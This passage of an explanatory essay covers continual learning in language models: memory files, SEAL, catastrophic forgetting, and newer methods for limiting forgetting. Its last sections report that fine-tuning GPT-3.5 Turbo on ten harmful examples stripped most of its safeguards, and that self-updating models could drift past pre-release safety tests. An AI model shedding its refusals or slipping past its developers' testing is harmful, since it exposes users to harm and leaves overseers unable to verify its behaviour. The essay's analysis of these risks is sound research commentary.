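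Amodei's proposal lengthens the episode, but nothing learned carries over after it ends. This would make no practical difference if an episode could last for a whole career. A million-token context holds about 700,000 words, but a typical correct solution to an ARC puzzle from Qwen3.8-27B took about 38,000 tokens, so about 26 such solutions would fill it. Longer contexts also need much more computation, because a standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so ten times the length means about a hundred times as many comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues add that long contexts can overload a model's attention and don't scale to work that takes weeks. They call relying on long contexts a "capability contortion", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a serious weakness.

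Software can extend a model's context by summarizing it. This worked very well on ARC-AGI-3, and less well for Patel, who found that Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement to a program because the summary had left out the reason for it. The results probably differ because the rules of a small game fit in a few lines, while an editor's sense of what will bore an audience is hard to write down at all.

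Two replies under Patel's essay accept that learning on the job matters but expect it to arrive differently. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting a little, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He thinks current models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more experience for each improvement, but that these are differences of degree. He also thinks most of the models' failures at useful work have other causes, such as confusion. The second commenter, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expects AI systems to speed up the research. He pictures companies retraining their models weekly and then daily on records of recent work, until a more elegant method replaces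 the retraining.

### Notes from a hundred games of tic-tac-toe

A file of notes can last through any number of episodes, but how useful it is depends on what goes into it. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested this on tic-tac-toe with GPT-5 nano, a small model. The opponent never makes a mistake, so the model can do no better than draw. A program saves each of the model's moves along with the position and the outcome. Before the next decision, the program finds saved positions similar to the current one and adds them to the prompt.

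A game's outcome is known only at the end, which makes it hard to judge individual moves. Suppose the model makes three sound moves, then a blunder, and loses. A simple memory marks all four moves as bad, which discourages the model from making the three good ones in later games. Rada and Lisý's system, REAPER, has a language model review each finished game and rate every move separately. After every 20 games, it also rewrites a short list of general rules, which it gives the player even in new positions.

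| Memory, after 100 practice games | Games drawn |
|---|---|
| Past moves marked by the final result | 81.8% |
| Past moves reviewed one by one | 82.6% |
| Reviews and general rules | 86.8% |

The full REAPER system cut the share of games that fell short of a draw from 18.2% to 13.2%. Reviews alone made hardly any difference, even though the system distills its rules from them. REAPER also used fewer tokens per move than the simple memory, so the model was not just thinking for longer.

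A program that regularly rewrites its list of rules can drop a rule that later games contradict. But the new list still depends on the model's interpretation of its games, which can be wrong.

The gain is real but small. GPT-5 nano had already learned tic-tac-toe in training, so the memory corrected its play at a familiar game. After 100 practice games, it still failed to draw about one game in eight, while a casual human player can master the game with little practice. Rada and Lisý first tried a direct adaptation of Memento, an existing memory system for answering questions and using tools. It never drew a game, mostly because of invalid moves and answers that the program couldn't read. They leave open whether their approach would work in larger games.

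### A model that writes its own lessons

The alternative is to change the weights. Test-time training does this for a single puzzle and then discards the changes. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT wanted a model to retain new information permanently and to get better at preparing that information for itself. They presented their method, SEAL, in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025).

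A plain passage is poor training material. Suppose a text states that a bridge opened in 1932, two years late. A model trained on that sentence learns to reproduce it, but may not be able to answer "When should the bridge have opened?" A useful note would spell out that the planned date was 1930. SEAL trains a model to write such notes:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several alternative sets of notes.
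2. For each set, a program makes a copy of the model and trains it on the notes.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program trains the original model to write more notes like those that produced the best answers.

This is meta-learning with new roles for the two loops. The inner loop updates the model's weights, and the outer loop teaches the model what to feed into that update. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights, then tested it on new passages.

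| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% |

After SEAL training, the small model's own notes were about as useful to it as notes written by a much larger model. It still got more than half the questions about the passages wrong, though it could have answered them far more easily with the text in its prompt.

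A second experiment used ARC puzzles and a model with 1 billion weights. The model chose how to train on each puzzle, for example which rotated copies to use and how large the corrections should be, rather than writing notes. Its success rate was 0% with examples in the prompt alone, 20% with its own untrained choices and 72.5% after SEAL. The last figure is the share of training plans that worked. The model proposed five plans for each of eight puzzles, and 29 of the 40 succeeded. The researchers had also picked puzzles that a model of this size could solve with the right plan. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* treats the 72.5% as a share of puzzles, describing a model that went from solving none of the test puzzles to solving over 70% of them.

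SEAL's reward comes from questions with known answers, which people learning a job rarely get. Patel had doubted that models could set themselves suitable practice problems across many kinds of work. SEAL is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds for each set of notes it tries.

Its biggest weakness was forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another and kept the changes, its accuracy on earlier passages fell as the updates accumulated. The reward had not included remembering earlier material, and the researchers suggest penalizing such losses.

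### Why new lessons erase old ones

A network with only two weights can show what goes wrong. Its output is

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights start at 1. Its old skill is to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), which it does correctly, since 1 + 1 = 2. Now it has to learn to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). Its present answer is 1. Because the second input is zero, gradient descent changes only the first weight, and raises it to 3. The new answer is right, but the old one is now 3 + 1 = 4.

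The network could have had both skills. With weights of 3 and −1, it outputs 3 for the new question and 3 − 1 = 2 for the old one. Training didn't find that solution because it no longer included the old question, so errors on that question couldn't correct the weights. Training that alternates between the two questions does find the solution. Researchers call this loss of an old skill catastrophic forgetting. It happens because many skills share the same weights, which is also why learning one thing can help with another.

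The oldest remedy for forgetting is to train the model on the old material along with the new. This takes a lot of compute when the old material is most of the internet, and it is impossible for a customer who doesn't have the data. So researchers have looked for ways to limit forgetting without retraining on the old material.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a model a large store of memory slots, of which it uses only a few at a time. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on a standard set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% after training a small set of added weights, for the same amount of new learning. The method suits separate facts well, but a skill such as editing, which affects nearly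 every sentence, would be harder to confine to a few slots.

In a finished transformer, the activations change with every token and the weights never change. Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) adds rates between these two extremes. It treats a model as a set of learning processes nested inside each other, each with its own rate of updating. One block of weights might change every hundred tokens, another every 10,000 and another every million (the numbers are illustrative). The fast block can follow the current conversation. Each update to the slow block draws on a long stretch of tokens, so one odd conversation does little harm, and the slow block may still hold something that the fast block has overwritten.

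Their test model, Hope, did better than standard transformers of similar size at predicting text, answering common-sense questions and finding details in long documents. The largest version had 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Updating blocks at different speeds slows forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because even a slow block has to overwrite some of what it learned when a million tokens of evidence contradict it. The results are encouraging for the design, but they are far from showing that a model could keep learning through six months in a job.

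Idan Shenfeld and colleagues took another route in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). Two copies of a model get the same problem, but only one has a worked example in its prompt. The copy without the example writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each word towards those of the other copy. Because the model practises on text it might have written anyway, training doesn't pull it towards somebody else's style. The model learned new tasks better than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less. It also picked up several skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, though a few skills in a row is still a mild test of forgetting. In effect, the method moves what a model learned from its prompt into its weights, which is the step missing from Patel's sessions.

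According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The published tests of that algorithm, in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024), mainly concern a different problem, which is that networks trained on a very long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. The algorithm prevents this by regularly resetting a few little-used units, since fresh units help with learning. No one has yet shown whether the same ideas will also protect old skills in a large model.

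### Why retention has not appeared by itself

People designed all of these methods, choosing what to save, when to update the weights and which losses to guard against. Even the bandit-playing networks of 2016 kept their memory from one run to the next only because Duan and colleagues chose not to reset it.

Learning within an episode could emerge from text prediction because a network's activations already carry information forward, and using them well lowers its errors. But a network in ordinary training has no means of changing its own weights or leaving a file for a later document. Training can't reinforce something the network is unable to do, so we should not expect larger networks or more varied text alone to produce learning that outlasts the episode.

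Once engineers give a model a place to write, how the model uses it can be partly emergent. A model that reads its old notes and acts on them relies on in-context learning, as does the better-informed copy in Shenfeld and colleagues' method. An agent with permission to save files might also start leaving itself unrequested reminders if its training ran over many sessions and rewarded success in the later ones. This would resemble LaMer, whose training rewarded notes that helped on the next attempt. The behavior would be emergent only if the developers had set up the sessions for a purpose other than encouraging such reminders.

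### Tests made before release

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, assuming it will not change afterwards. Mint points out that if a model's weights change in use, such tests show only what it could do when tested. The article adds that regulators use a model's size, or the computation used to train it, as a rough guide to its abilities. A small model that keeps learning could become far more capable than its size suggests without crossing a regulatory threshold. One that learned from a law firm's files might become exceptionally good at finding loopholes for criminals.

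The worry is sound, but the article also suggests that safety concerns are probably all that keeps companies from selling such models. A simpler explanation, supported by the experiments with SEAL and its successors, is that the methods still lose old knowledge or depend on rewards that ordinary work doesn't provide.

Forgetting is a safety problem, because a model's refusal of dangerous requests is also learned. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. A model that updated itself every night could lose safeguards in the same way without anyone intending it, so its developer would have to repeat at least some of its safety tests regularly.

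Amodei said in another interview in February 2026 that agents currently run with fixed weights, so the difficulty lies in the enormous number of situations they meet. Memory files already complicate this, because a tester who starts each trial with an empty memory learns little about how the same system behaves after six months of notes. The software around a model can also change its results enormously, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. People can at least read the notes, delete them or copy them into a test, whereas nobody can yet read a list of what a night's training has changed in billions of weights.
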